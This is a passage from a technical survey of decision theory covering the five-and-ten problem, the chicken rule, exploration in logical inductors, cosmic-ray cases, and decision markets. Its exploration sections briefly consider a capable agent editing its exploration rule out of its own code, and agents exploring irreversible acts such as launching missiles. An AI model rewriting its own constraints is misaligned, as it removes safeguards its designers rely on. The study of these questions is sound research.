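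If the agent's search has a length limit, this proof remains short even when the limit is very large. Any proof that act 1 pays 10 must be longer than the limit, because otherwise the agent would find it and perform act 1. The shorter proof therefore gives the wrong answer. The *Counterexample* post attributes this to reasoning from the act back to its cause, in which PA infers from act 1 that the search succeeded. In a causal diagram, one can prevent this kind of inference by deleting the arrows into the act before computing a counterfactual expectation, but nobody had an equally good method for logical reasoning.

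Another proposal, in *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, is that the agent should reason about invented agents instead of itself. It can work out that a program that simply takes the ten would receive $10. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this kind of substitution gives the right values in simple universes. It is harder when the universe contains other copies of the agent, such as the one a predictor runs in Newcomb's problem, because the agent would have to replace those copies too, and they may not look like its own code. Nesov remarked that an agent able to find them all would already have solved the problem. Demski and Garrabrant note that the right answer looks obvious to someone outside the problem because whoever describes the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe.

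### The chicken rule

Slepnev's 2011 agent doesn't try to recognise spurious conditionals. It uses an idea of Vladimir Nesov's to prevent them from being provable:

1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't perform some act, perform that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that the act provably leads to.
3. Perform the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is the *chicken rule*, which Nesov originally worded as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." It is named after the game in which two drivers head straight towards each other and the first to swerve loses. People also call it "playing chicken with the universe".

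The proof that the agent takes the five relied on the fact that if "the agent doesn't take the ten" were provable, it would be true. With the chicken rule, a proof of that sentence would make the agent take the ten, so the sentence would be false. Löb's theorem therefore no longer applies, and if PA is sound, it can't prove the sentence.

Without that proof, the agent can't underestimate the ten. PA proves from the universe's code that A = 10 → U = 10. If it also proved that A = 10 → U = 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which it can't do. So the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes the ten. Slepnev gives the same argument for Newcomb's problem, where the universe runs the agent's program once to fill the boxes and again to determine its choice. The agent proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes one.

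A sound agent never finds a proof that would trigger the chicken rule. The rule works by preventing the agent from proving, for any act, that it won't perform that act, so the agent also can't prove which of two acts it will perform. Someone who assumes that PA is sound can work out that the agent takes the ten, but the agent can't follow this reasoning within PA. Slepnev confirmed that it also can't prove that its list of payoffs contains no spurious ones.

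Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and doubts whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. In one system for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, an agent that immediately took any act it assigned probability zero might raise that probability only to an infinitesimal amount. The rule can also lead to a bad choice, as in the Troll Bridge problem.

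### Agents with an oracle that leave the rule out

An agent with a provability oracle can avoid taking the five without an explicit chicken rule. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev describes an agent that collects every provable conditional from an act to an outcome, then performs the act in the conditional with the best outcome.

In the five-and-ten problem, A = 10 → U = 10 is always in the collection, so the agent picks a conditional with a payoff of 10. The only other conditional with that payoff is A = 5 → U = 10, which PA can prove only by proving that the agent doesn't take the five. If PA is sound, the agent then doesn't take the five, so it takes the ten. Having A = 10 → U = 0 in the collection too would do no harm, because the agent judges each act by the best outcome it can prove for that act.

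Some spurious conditionals can remain. Fallenstein pointed out that if the agent breaks ties in favour of the ten, it provably takes the ten, and A = 5 → U = 10 is then provable too. This is harmless because the agent already gets the most it can. In problems with a limited number of outcomes, where every act provably leads to one of them, such an agent either obtains the best possible outcome or proves no spurious counterfactuals.

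This agent's code doesn't include the chicken rule, but the agent behaves as if it did. Demski observed that if an agent could prove it wouldn't perform an act, it could also prove that the act had wonderful consequences, and would then want to perform it. Benson-Tilsen reached a similar conclusion about search order. In that model, the only search that guarantees the best result in every simple universe starts each act's list with the best conceivable payoff. If an agent using this search proved it wouldn't perform an act, it would record that payoff for the act and so have a reason to perform it.

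### A wealthy trader in a logical inductor

Most agents have no oracle and must estimate what they can't prove. A *logical inductor* makes such estimates with a market whose traders are computer programs. Each day the market prices tickets that pay $1 if a mathematical sentence is true, while a separate process slowly proves sentences and settles the bets. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its prices then behave like sensible probabilities. For instance, if nobody has yet computed some very distant digit of π, a ticket on that digit being 7 should cost about 10 cents.

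Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day. The agent uses the prices in a logical inductor's market to compute its evidential expectation for each act, and takes the better one. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor for which the agent keeps taking the five instead of learning to take the ten, because a single trader starts with most of the money.

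Suppose this trader has $1,000 and the others have $10 between them. It offers tickets for 1 cent each that pay $1 if U = 10, on condition that the agent takes the ten. The other traders may know that these tickets are worth $1. Their $10 buys 1,000 of them, but the wealthy trader can cover them all, so the price stays at 1 cent. The agent concludes from the price that the ten almost certainly doesn't pay 10. The wealthy trader also bets, correctly, that the five pays 5. The agent therefore takes the five, the market cancels the bets about the ten, and the other traders get their $10 back. The next day the wealthy trader still has its $1,000 and makes the same offer.

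The trader's prices are absurd, but nobody can profit from them, so the market still satisfies the definition of a logical inductor. This can happen even when the price of "A = 10" is above zero. The conditional probability of a payoff of 10 given "A = 10" is then defined, but a wealthy trader can set it almost anywhere.

More computing power would let the market settle more sentences and admit cleverer traders, but even they could take the wealthy trader's money only if the agent took the ten, and it won't take the ten until the price changes. Each day the agent takes the five, which confirms that taking the five yields 5 but leaves the bets about the ten unsettled. Prediction markets on the options open to a company or government have a similar problem when the bets on rejected options are called off.

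One reader commented that agents with a provability oracle don't have this problem, which suggests that it comes from approximating such agents. Another replied that the market could solve this example if its prices were consistent with logic and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. The prices would then have to reflect that the ten pays 10, since that follows from the universe's code. But Garrabrant's example represents harder decisions, where the agent can't prove what an act leads to in the time it has and must learn from experience.

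Garrabrant proves only that such a market can exist, and a typical logical inductor might not have a trader this wealthy and perverse. When a reader asked how representative the example was, another replied that researchers often study worst cases because the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely. He expected such problems to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called this a difficult question.

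The first reader also suggested funding extra traders to bet on every act, so that the market always gave each act at least a small probability. The wealthy trader would lose nothing from this, because its bets are settled only if the agent takes the ten. Garrabrant discusses forced exploration, the probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule. The first time forced exploration made the agent take the ten, the wealthy trader would have to pay $1,000 on tickets it had sold for $10.

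## Forced exploration: the cosmic ray problem and the equally informed predictor

Because the agent learns from experience, forced exploration can bankrupt the wealthy trader only if the agent actually takes the ten when market prices favor not taking it. Forced exploration is therefore more demanding than the chicken rule, which never triggers if the agent's axioms are sound.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

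The probabilistic version of the rule replaces "if I have proved that I won't" with "if I think it very unlikely that I will". *What Would I Do? Self-Prediction in Simple Algorithms* (Garrabrant, 2020) builds up to this version from programs that use a logical inductor to predict their own output. The simplest program outputs "left" if the inductor gives "left" a probability below 1/2, and "right" otherwise. If that probability stayed above 1/2, the program would keep outputting "right", and the inductor's traders could make money by betting against "left". The probability therefore settles at 1/2, and the inductor can't predict the outputs any better than coin tosses, although the program uses no random numbers. If the threshold is 1/10, the probability settles at 1/10.

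Garrabrant then uses this trick to make an agent explore. In his example, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. An agent that simply picks the action with the higher estimated chance of winning may go right forever, just as the agent misled by the wealthy trader keeps taking the five. The improved agent goes left if its probability of going left is below ε, goes right if its probability of going right is below ε, and otherwise picks the action that looks better. If ε is 1%, it ends up going left 99% of the time. A listener thought it was a shame to need a rule for actions the agent would probably never take. Garrabrant agreed that the rule was "pretty awful", but pointed out that the agent would in fact take them with probability ε.

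Uncertainty about its own action isn't enough if the agent never acts differently. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem has proved that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0, but takes the ten with probability ε anyway. It expects an average of 5 − 5ε and receives 5 + 5ε. What it proved is therefore false, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails. When a commenter suggested a scheme like this to add a little uncertainty, Garrabrant replied that it added a little exploration. He thought things would be worse with uncertainty alone.

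A random number generator can do the same job more simply, and it can also supply the independence that Demski's four conditions require.

### The cosmic ray problem

An evidential expectation can mislead even when the act has positive probability, as with the driver who leaves the motorway early only when she is ill. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that will take the best available act only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. Conditional on taking that act, the agent would pay a large sum to be reset, so the best act looks terrible.

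The researcher Alex Appel put payoffs on a similar case. Going left is worth 0 and going right costs 10. A cosmic ray can also send the agent right, and a ray does a further 1,000 units of damage. Say that a ray strikes with probability one in a million, and that the agent otherwise goes right only when exploration makes it, with probability e. Then, very nearly:

P(ray | right) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + e)

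E(U | right) = −10 − 1,000 × P(ray | right)

| Probability of exploring right | P(ray \| right) | E(U \| right) | Cost of exploring, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 1 | −1,010 | 0 |
| one in a billion | 0.999 | −1,009 | 0.00000001 |
| one in a million | 0.5 | −510 | 0.00001 |
| one in a thousand | 0.001 | −11 | 0.01 |

The counterfactual expectation of going right is about −10, since deciding to go right doesn't attract cosmic rays. To estimate this within 1 unit, the agent has to explore once in a thousand rounds. Over a million rounds, it loses 10,000 units by going right about 1,000 times to explore, compared with 1,010 units from the one cosmic ray it can expect. To get within 0.1 units, it would have to explore once in a hundred rounds and lose ten times as much by exploring.

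In this problem the money is wasted, because the agent should go left on any of these estimates. Accuracy matters if going right is the better act. Suppose going right earns 10 instead of costing 10. An agent that goes right only when a ray strikes will value going right at −990 and give up 10 units in nearly every round. If it explores once in 10,000 rounds, its estimate rises to about 0.1, just enough for it to go right on purpose. Rays then cause a negligible share of its trips to the right, and the estimate climbs to nearly 10. But an agent that doesn't already know how often rays strike can't know how much exploration it needs.

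*Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. Suppose the agent's probability of both going right and being struck is too high by one in a million. If it goes right once in 1,000 rounds, its expectation for going right is off by 1 unit. If it goes right once in 100,000 rounds, the same error puts that expectation off by 100 units.

Appel raised the cosmic ray case as an objection to Demski's first Dutch book, in which the agent makes a side bet as part of its act and then sells it back at a loss. Appel argued that the bookmaker could profit from the agent's two different expectations for going right only by making the agent go right. If the side bet costs 1 and pays 12 when the agent goes right without being struck, going right with the bet is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, so the agent goes right deliberately. Going right is then no longer evidence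 of a ray, so the agent still expects its 12 and won't sell the bet for half a unit. Appel concluded that Demski had a Dutch book for Death in Damascus but not for causal agents in general.

Demski answered with bets too small to make going right attractive. Before the choice, the agent can pay one millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 if it goes right and a ray strikes. The ticket is worth two millionths, so the agent buys it. During the choice, the bookmaker offers the agent a tenth of a millionth for a promise to pay 2 in the same event. An agent about to go left supposes that it will owe nothing, so it accepts. It then loses nine tenths of a millionth whatever happens. Demski granted that such losses are tiny but did not see that as a problem.

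The smaller bets deal with Appel's point, but they have the same problem as the insurance against a seizure. Demski's agent accepts because it supposes that it *goes* left, which rules out a ray. It would refuse if it supposed only that it *decided* to go left.

### A predictor that knows what the agent knows

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant raises a deeper objection to exploration than the utility it loses. An act may have different consequences when the agent chooses it because it looks best than when the exploration rule selects it. The difference may be trivial, such as how long the program runs, but it is serious when other people's behaviour depends on what they expect the agent to do.

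In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is no better informed than the agent because both use the same logical inductor. The agent earns something for taking a $10 bill and far more if the predictor expects it to take a $5 bill. To restate this with the more familiar boxes, let p be the inductor's probability that the agent will take one box, and let the predictor put $1,000,000 × p in the opaque box. The agent performs its usual act in 99% of rounds and explores the other act in 1%. Neither the agent nor the predictor can foresee when it will explore.

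| Usual act | Money in the opaque box | Payoff of the usual act | Payoff of the explored act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 | $10,000 |

Suppose the agent starts out taking one box. It gets $1,000 more in the few rounds when it takes both, so it learns to take both. The predictor learns this too and puts less in the opaque box. The agent still tries one box now and then, but each time it finds $10,000 and misses the extra $1,000. It can read p in the market, so it concludes that the large prizes disappeared because p fell, not because its own habit changed. Its evidential expectations therefore match the causal ones, and taking both boxes looks better by $1,000 whatever p is.

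The agent has correctly measured what happens when it does something nobody foresaw, so in a sense it has learned the truth, as two-boxers will say. But it now earns about $11,000 a round, while an agent that reliably took one box would earn $990,000. Exploration can't measure the effect of being reliable, because an exploratory act is designed to be unexpected. Garrabrant says that, for the same reason, the agent learns to betray an imitator of similar ability in a prisoner's dilemma.

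If the predictor can also foresee the exploration, the agent learns to take one box instead, because it finds the million whenever it tries one box and only the small box's money whenever it tries both. But Demski noticed that predictors this good cause another problem for agents that use the below-ε rule. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if the agent will leave the small one behind. An agent that kept seeing full boxes would become nearly certain that it takes one box when it sees a full one. The rule would then make it take both, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only a limited number of times, and the large box is always empty after that.

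In XOR Blackmail, a letter arrives if either there has been a disaster or the agent would pay, but not both. The same rule produces the right behaviour here, but the agent refuses to pay because it expects to pay, a reason Demski called "bonkers". Suppose disasters happen once in 10,000 rounds and ε is 1%. If the agent were usually willing to pay, it would pay on nearly every letter it received, so on opening one it would be more than 99% sure of paying, and the rule would make it refuse. As a result, it is willing to pay in only about 1% of rounds and avoids most of the letters. Whenever it does receive one, it is still about 99% sure that it will pay.

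Exploration can't teach the agent everything, even with a powerful predictor. In another of Garrabrant's cases, the agent sees a random bit that the predictor can't see. When the bit is 1, the agent earns a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five had the bit been 0. The agent ought to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when the bit is 1. But taking the five when the bit is 0 earns it nothing extra in that round, and when the bit is 1, it can't affect what it would have done had the bit been 0, so it learns to take the ten every time. The reward depends on the agent's *policy*, its rule for responding to what it sees, but exploration tries out single acts. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player who wants to hide a strong hand has to behave the same way with a weak one.

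*Predictable Exploration* (2017) suggests exploring in a way that others can predict. If the predictor knew that the agent was about to try one box, it would fill the box, and the agent would learn that it earns more by being predictable. But the agent's own market could also predict the trial, and its expectations for the other act would again be undefined or unreliable. The proposed solution is to let an early state of the market make the decision, since that state can't predict the exploration but a market that has run for longer can. The drawback is that a less developed reasoner makes the choice, and nobody knows which states are too early to use.

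In the prisoner's dilemma, exploring predictably makes matters worse, because an opponent who foresees cooperation can exploit it. *Predictable Exploration* therefore proposes exploring whole policies instead of single acts. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with slightly higher probability than it expects its opponent to. If the opponent understands the game and sees that it is facing NicerBot, it does best to cooperate, so the agent learns that NicerBot is a good policy. Opponents that learn by exploring single acts would still defect against NicerBot, and a shrewd opponent might refuse to cooperate until the agent tried a more generous policy.

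### Acts that cannot be undone

Someone who follows CDT and accepts taking both boxes still has a reason to dislike forced exploration. *Musings on Exploration* lists acts that an agent shouldn't try just to see what happens, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of trying a fatal act each round, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 rounds and a 99.3% chance within 5,000.

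One reply is that an agent needn't do most of the exploring itself. A very large program can simulate slightly smaller versions of itself facing the same choice and learn from the ones that explored. Only a few agents in the series would be harmed. This explains how an agent could learn about a choice it faces only once, but it doesn't make the agent safer afterwards, because the usual algorithms never stop exploring.

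*Musings on Exploration* also predicts that a capable agent would edit the exploration rule out of its own code. A commenter objected that the agent would keep the rule if it understood that it needed it to evaluate alternatives. That seems right for the chicken rule, which a sound agent never has to act on, but less convincing for a rule that will eventually make the agent fly into the ground.

*Musings on Exploration* instead favours exploring only for the value of the information. Suppose an agent can earn 5 a round for certain, and thinks there is a 10% chance that another act yields 10 every time and a 90% chance that it yields nothing. Trying the other act once loses 4 on average, because the agent gives up 5 for an expected 1. If the trial succeeds, the agent gains an extra 5 in every later round, so the expected gain before the trial is 0.5 per later round. The trial is therefore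 worthwhile if more than eight rounds will follow it. By the same reasoning, the agent should leave the missiles alone, since no later round could make up for the loss.

This makes exploration depend on the agent's existing beliefs, and bad ones can keep it from ever exploring. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. If AIXI's starting probabilities strongly favour a world in which it goes to hell for departing from some arbitrary sequence of acts, it never departs from the sequence and never learns that there is no hell. *Musings on Exploration* proposes that a young agent should hand the choice to a human adviser whenever it suspects a trap. It predicts that the agent could later rule out most imaginary traps by indirect evidence, such as small experiments in uninhabited places. One commenter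 doubted that such evidence would always exist, and noted that calculating the best plan, including the value of information, can take far more computing than running a simple exploration algorithm.

Demski illustrates the choice with a *scary door*. An agent suspects that doors of a certain shade of red hide monsters that would destroy the universe, and it can find out only by opening one. To be sure of learning to act well in every world it might be in, the agent has to open a door. But if it does what looks best by its own beliefs, it may never open one, even if there are no monsters. No exploration rule can guarantee both that the agent will learn to act well in every world and that it will always follow its beliefs.

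### Exploring less and less

An agent could explore less often as it learns, rather than at a constant rate. The obvious schedule, a probability of 1/n on day n, fails in a logical inductor, and Garrabrant says that every schedule fails if the probability of exploring shrinks to zero at a quickly computable rate.

Suppose a wealthy trader wants to stop the agent from going left on days 2, 4, 8, 16, ..., and does so by setting the market's estimate for going left to zero on those days, as in the five-and-ten problem. A second trader keeps the price of "the agent goes left" just above 1/n, so that the below-ε rule never applies. If the second trader has to buy one $1 ticket each time, it loses about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... dollars, which never adds up to more than $1. With a fixed threshold of 1%, it would lose a cent on each of these days and eventually run out of money. These days become rarer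 over time, but they might be the ones that matter.

Garrabrant says the agent can avoid this by exploring infinitely often within every set of days that a fast program could pick out, while the overall share of exploring days still goes to zero. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) found a gap in the natural proof that such exploration continues. The proof relies on a trader that sells tickets on exploration and would make unlimited profit if exploration stopped. If news of whether the agent explored arrives very late, the trader's possible debts can grow without limit before its bets are settled. If the trader waits for old bets to be settled before making new ones, the price of exploration falls so low in the meantime that its total profit stays limited. A later comment closes the gap by assuming that the news always arrives within a delay computable in advance.

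If an agent explores with a frequency that tends to zero, its average loss from exploring becomes negligible. Irreversible acts are still dangerous, because a single one can do permanent harm and an agent that explores such an act infinitely often will eventually take it.

### Infinitesimal probabilities and the trembling hand

Jessica Taylor uses limits to get the benefit of exploration in the five-and-ten problem without making the agent explore. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018), she notes that an agent can consistently believe that it always takes the five and that taking the ten would be a disaster. But this state is extremely unstable, because the agent's estimate of the payoff from taking the ten becomes perfect as soon as it assigns any nonzero probability to doing so.

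Her agent consults a *conditional oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether the probability of one program's output, given another's, is above or below some number. The agent's choice depends on the oracle's answers, so the answers have to be correct about a world that they help to determine. Taylor builds on the reflective oracles in Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An ordinary oracle of this sort could give any answer about an act of probability zero. Taylor requires its answers to be limits of the answers it would give if every possible set of answers had some positive probability. In each of those cases the agent occasionally takes the ten, and the ten pays more. The limiting answers must therefore also show the ten paying more, so the agent takes it with probability 1. Taylor proves that oracles meeting this condition exist.

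She compares the condition to Reinhard Selten's *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* from game theory. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both win a prize only if both choose A. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. Selten adds the possibility that a player's hand trembles and makes the wrong move. However small the chance that the other player slips into A, choosing A is then better, so the equilibrium at B is not trembling-hand perfect. Selten's players, like the agents in Taylor's limit, need not actually slip, whereas an agent under forced exploration does slip and does worse as a result.

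Selten also assumes that the players' slips are independent of each other, and this kind of assumption causes trouble for Taylor's method, because a cosmic ray both causes a slip and does damage of its own. If the ray's probability stays at one in a million while the probability of exploring goes to zero, the evidential expectation of going right tends to −1,010, the worst figure in the table. If both go to zero at the same rate, the limit is −510. If the ray's probability shrinks much faster, the limit is −10. As with the strips around the equator, the answer depends on how one approaches zero. Taylor's limits settle the five-and-ten problem because there the ten pays the same whatever makes the agent take it.

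The nearby cases can also contain strange behaviour. Taylor handles a choice among three acts by splitting it between two agents, where the first either acts or passes control to the second. The first might never pass control because it expects the second to choose badly, which would leave the second with no reason to choose well. Taylor at first argued that her limits rule this out, then added a note that they sometimes don't.

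*An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) calls exploration a hack and says that good decisions shouldn't need a trembling hand, because the right theory should work with the uncertainty an agent naturally has. The aim is attractive, but in the cosmic ray problem that uncertainty comes from the possibility of a ray, and relying on it gives the figure of −1,010.

### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, stop asking what an untaken option would have paid. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. It considers a large set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option every round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also states its own estimate of what it will get. It has to meet two requirements:

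- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of rewards below promises in those tests grows without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem with rewards of 0.5 and 1, suppose the agent keeps taking the five and estimating 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the ten and promises 1, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields exactly 1, so the shortfall stays at zero and the agent may reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times. After that it must estimate 1, which it can earn on average only by taking the ten in nearly every round. A hypothesis that assigns the ten no value can't prevent this, because hypotheses gain influence only by promising more, whereas the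 wealthy trader's power came entirely from pessimism that nobody could test.

To show that such agents can exist, Oesterheld and colleagues run an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the money it has. The winner determines the agent's act, pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps overestimating rewards runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so even one that has failed will get another chance. The agent still explores with vanishing frequency, but only by taking acts that some hypothesis predicts will do well.

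The tests also help with the version of the cosmic ray problem in which going right earns 10. A hypothesis that promises slightly less than 10, suitably rescaled, is tested when the agent goes right on purpose. Rays strike in hardly any of those rounds, so the rewards are as high as promised and the agent learns to go right.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the theory to a simplified Adversarial Offer. One option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 0.5 is always right, so the agent must average at least 0.5, which requires taking the first option almost always. Many theories of learning instead judge an agent by its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what some other rule would have earned on the same rounds. This agent has high regret because the other option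 would have paid 1 in every round where it wasn't chosen, even though it pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it. An agent can achieve low regret here only by using random numbers that the environment can't predict, and Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require them. They add that reducing regret can reduce the rewards an agent actually gets.

They prove more generally that if some option guarantees a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can easily identify that option, it will learn to earn at least that much on average. The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The proof assumes that the million is there whenever the agent takes one box, even if it is only testing a hypothesis. A predictor that couldn't foresee the tests would leave the box almost empty during them, and the hypothesis that recommended one box would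 lose its money. The equally informed predictor is therefore still a problem. Two of these agents playing a prisoner's dilemma can end up cooperating, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

The theory describes what an agent learns in the limit, not how it should make any particular decision. It also counts only the current round's reward and ignores consequences for later rounds. If the agent considers every hypothesis that a fast program can compute, one of them recommends launching the missiles and promises a reward of 1. The agent has to test this hypothesis as long as its own estimate stays below 1.

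## Decision markets: conditional bets on options not chosen

A company or government can also let bets guide its choices by running a market among outside forecasters. For each option, it opens trading in tickets that pay $1 if the option succeeds. It then picks the option whose tickets trade at the highest price and refunds everyone who traded in the others. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* of this kind in 1999 and soon began to call their use in government *futarchy*, as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025). Under futarchy, voters would choose the goals and traders would predict which policies would achieve them.

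*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) examines when traders in such a market have a reason to be honest. The main obstacle is that bets on rejected options are refunded, because nobody finds out whether those forecasts were accurate.

### An error that costs the trader nothing

Suppose a manager is choosing between two developers. Developer A would finish the project on time with probability 0.6 and developer B with probability 0.8. The manager pays for forecasts by a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into an amount of money. Under her rule, a forecast of p carries a penalty of 100(1 − p)² dollars if the developer finishes on time and 100p² dollars if not. A trader who changes a forecast receives the old forecast's penalty minus the new one's. If she believes that the true probability is q and moves the forecast from r to p,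 she expects to receive

100(r − q)² − 100(p − q)²

This is highest when p equals q. Economists call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if an honest forecast is the only one that maximises the expected payment.

The forecasts stand at 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and one trader knows that A's should be 0.6. If she corrects only that forecast, the manager hires B and cancels all trades on A, so she earns nothing. If she also lowers B's forecast to 0.5, the manager hires A, and she expects to earn $1 for her correction. Her false forecast about B would lose her $9 on average if the manager hired B, but the manager cancels the trades on B. She lies about B only to profit from what she knows about A. Chen and colleagues give a similar example.

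The trick works only if nobody better informed trades after her. Someone who moved B's forecast back up to 0.8 would get B hired and expect to earn $9, which the first trader would have to pay. She therefore does best to trade just before the market closes.

### Hiring the worse developer on purpose

The manager could promise to hire the developer with the lower forecast 5% of the time. This is forced exploration by an institution, but on its own it doesn't remove the incentive to lie. An honest trader now expects 5 cents, because the manager hires A one time in twenty. A trader who lies about B expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50, or 50 cents.

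So the manager also divides each payment by the probability she had assigned to that hire. If B has the lower forecast and she hires B anyway, she multiplies the payments on B by 1/0.05, or 20. If she hires the favourite, she multiplies them by 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

| Final forecasts | Payment if she hires A | Payment if she hires B | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.6, B 0.8 (honest) | $20 (5% chance) | $0 (95% chance) | $1 |
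| A 0.6, B 0.5 | $1.05 (95% chance) | −$180 (5% chance) | −$8 |

The chance of each hire cancels against its multiplier. If the trader leaves the forecasts at a and b, her expected payment in dollars is

1 − 100(a − 0.6)² − 100(b − 0.8)²

whoever is more likely to get the job. Any departure from the truth about either developer lowers it, so she has no reason to influence the choice.

In return, the manager sometimes has to hire the wrong person. With honest forecasts, the chance that the project finishes on time falls from 0.8 to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.79. She can reduce this loss by exploring less, but then she needs a larger multiplier. Suppose a market opens at 0.5 and traders move the forecast to zero. If the manager then hires that developer by lot and the developer fails, she owes the traders $25 times the multiplier.

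| Chance of hiring the developer with the lower forecast | Multiplier | Chance of finishing on time (forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8) | Payment after a correct forecast of certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.79 | $500 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.798 | $2,500 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.7998 | $25,000 |

Her average payment doesn't depend on how often she explores, but she needs enough money for the largest payment she might owe. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the minimum probability of each choice from her budget. If traders have moved the forecasts from 0.5 to 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, the most she could owe before multiplying is $9 on A and $21 on B. With a budget of $180, she must hire A with probability at least 9/180, or 5%, and B with probability at least 21/180, or about 12%. She can give the remaining 83% to B. With a budget of $30, the minimum probabilities are 30% and 70%, which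 leaves her no discretion, and with less than $30 she can't run the market at all.

### Why every option needs a chance

According to Chen and colleagues, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to formalise the problem, in 2010. They studied an organiser who always picks the option with the best forecast. They showed that this organiser can pay a single expert so that he honestly reveals the best option. With a series of traders, however, no scoring rule makes each of them prefer an honest forecast.

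Chen and colleagues extend this result to every way of choosing. Their model has a finite number of options and outcomes. Traders forecast in turn, care only about their expected payments, and have no other interest in which option wins. The *decision rule* converts the final forecasts into a probability for each option, and the payments may depend on those probabilities. The rule has *full support* if it gives every option a positive probability whatever the final forecasts are. A decision market is strictly proper if an honest forecast has a higher expected payment than any other, whatever the trader believes, and even if a dishonest one would change the options' probabilities to any others the rule can produce. They prove that:

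- A payment rule that makes the market strictly proper exists if and only if the decision rule has full support.
- Given full support, one can construct such a payment rule by dividing any strictly proper scoring rule by the probability of the option chosen.
- If the payment rule is differentiable in the forecasts, payments in a strictly proper market must vary inversely with that probability.
- If the decision rule can bring some option's probability arbitrarily close to zero, a strictly proper market has no upper limit on the organiser's worst-case loss.

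Full support is necessary for a decision market to be strictly proper. Suppose that, for some final forecasts, the rule gives B no chance. Two traders agree about everything except B, which one thinks would succeed with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5. The organiser never pays for an outcome under B, so any given report has the same expected payment for both traders. But in a strictly proper market the first trader would expect a higher payment for reporting 0.8 than for reporting 0.5, and the second would expect the reverse, which is impossible if their expected payments are the same. Bets conditional on taking one box in Newcomb's problem fail in the same way if the agent is certain to take both.

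The theorem doesn't exclude markets in which traders do equally well by lying or being honest. For example, an organiser could pay everyone a flat fee, but would learn nothing from the forecasts. Strict properness also concerns only one forecast at a time, so a trader who expects to trade twice may still profit by misleading the others early on and correcting them later.

A more practical difficulty is that the organiser must follow the lottery after the market closes, when she already has the honest forecasts she wanted and no longer needs it. Chen and colleagues say it isn't credible that a manager would then hire the slower developer. If traders expect her to ignore the lottery, they have the same incentives as in the original market. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) treats the required bad choices as an inefficiency and tries to avoid them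 by having experts forecast a proxy.

### Why the organiser chose an option

Honest traders can also mislead the organiser, because a bet conditional on her picking A measures P(success | A) rather than P(success | do(A)). *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, uses the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to dismiss Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have also heard that the chair of the board hates Musk and might damage the company to hurt him. If she dismissed him, they would take the rumour more seriously. Tickets on the share price after a dismissal would therefore be cheap, even though the dismissal itself would help.

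*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point in 2015 with an imaginary election. The chance of a nuclear attack would be 2/7 whichever candidate someone made president, but the chance given that a particular candidate wins is different. Caspar Oesterheld noted in 2017 that futarchy in effect follows EDT.

Hanson calls the problem *decision selection bias* and has discussed it since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. He proposes letting the market make the decision, or letting insiders trade, and announcing exactly when the decision will be made.

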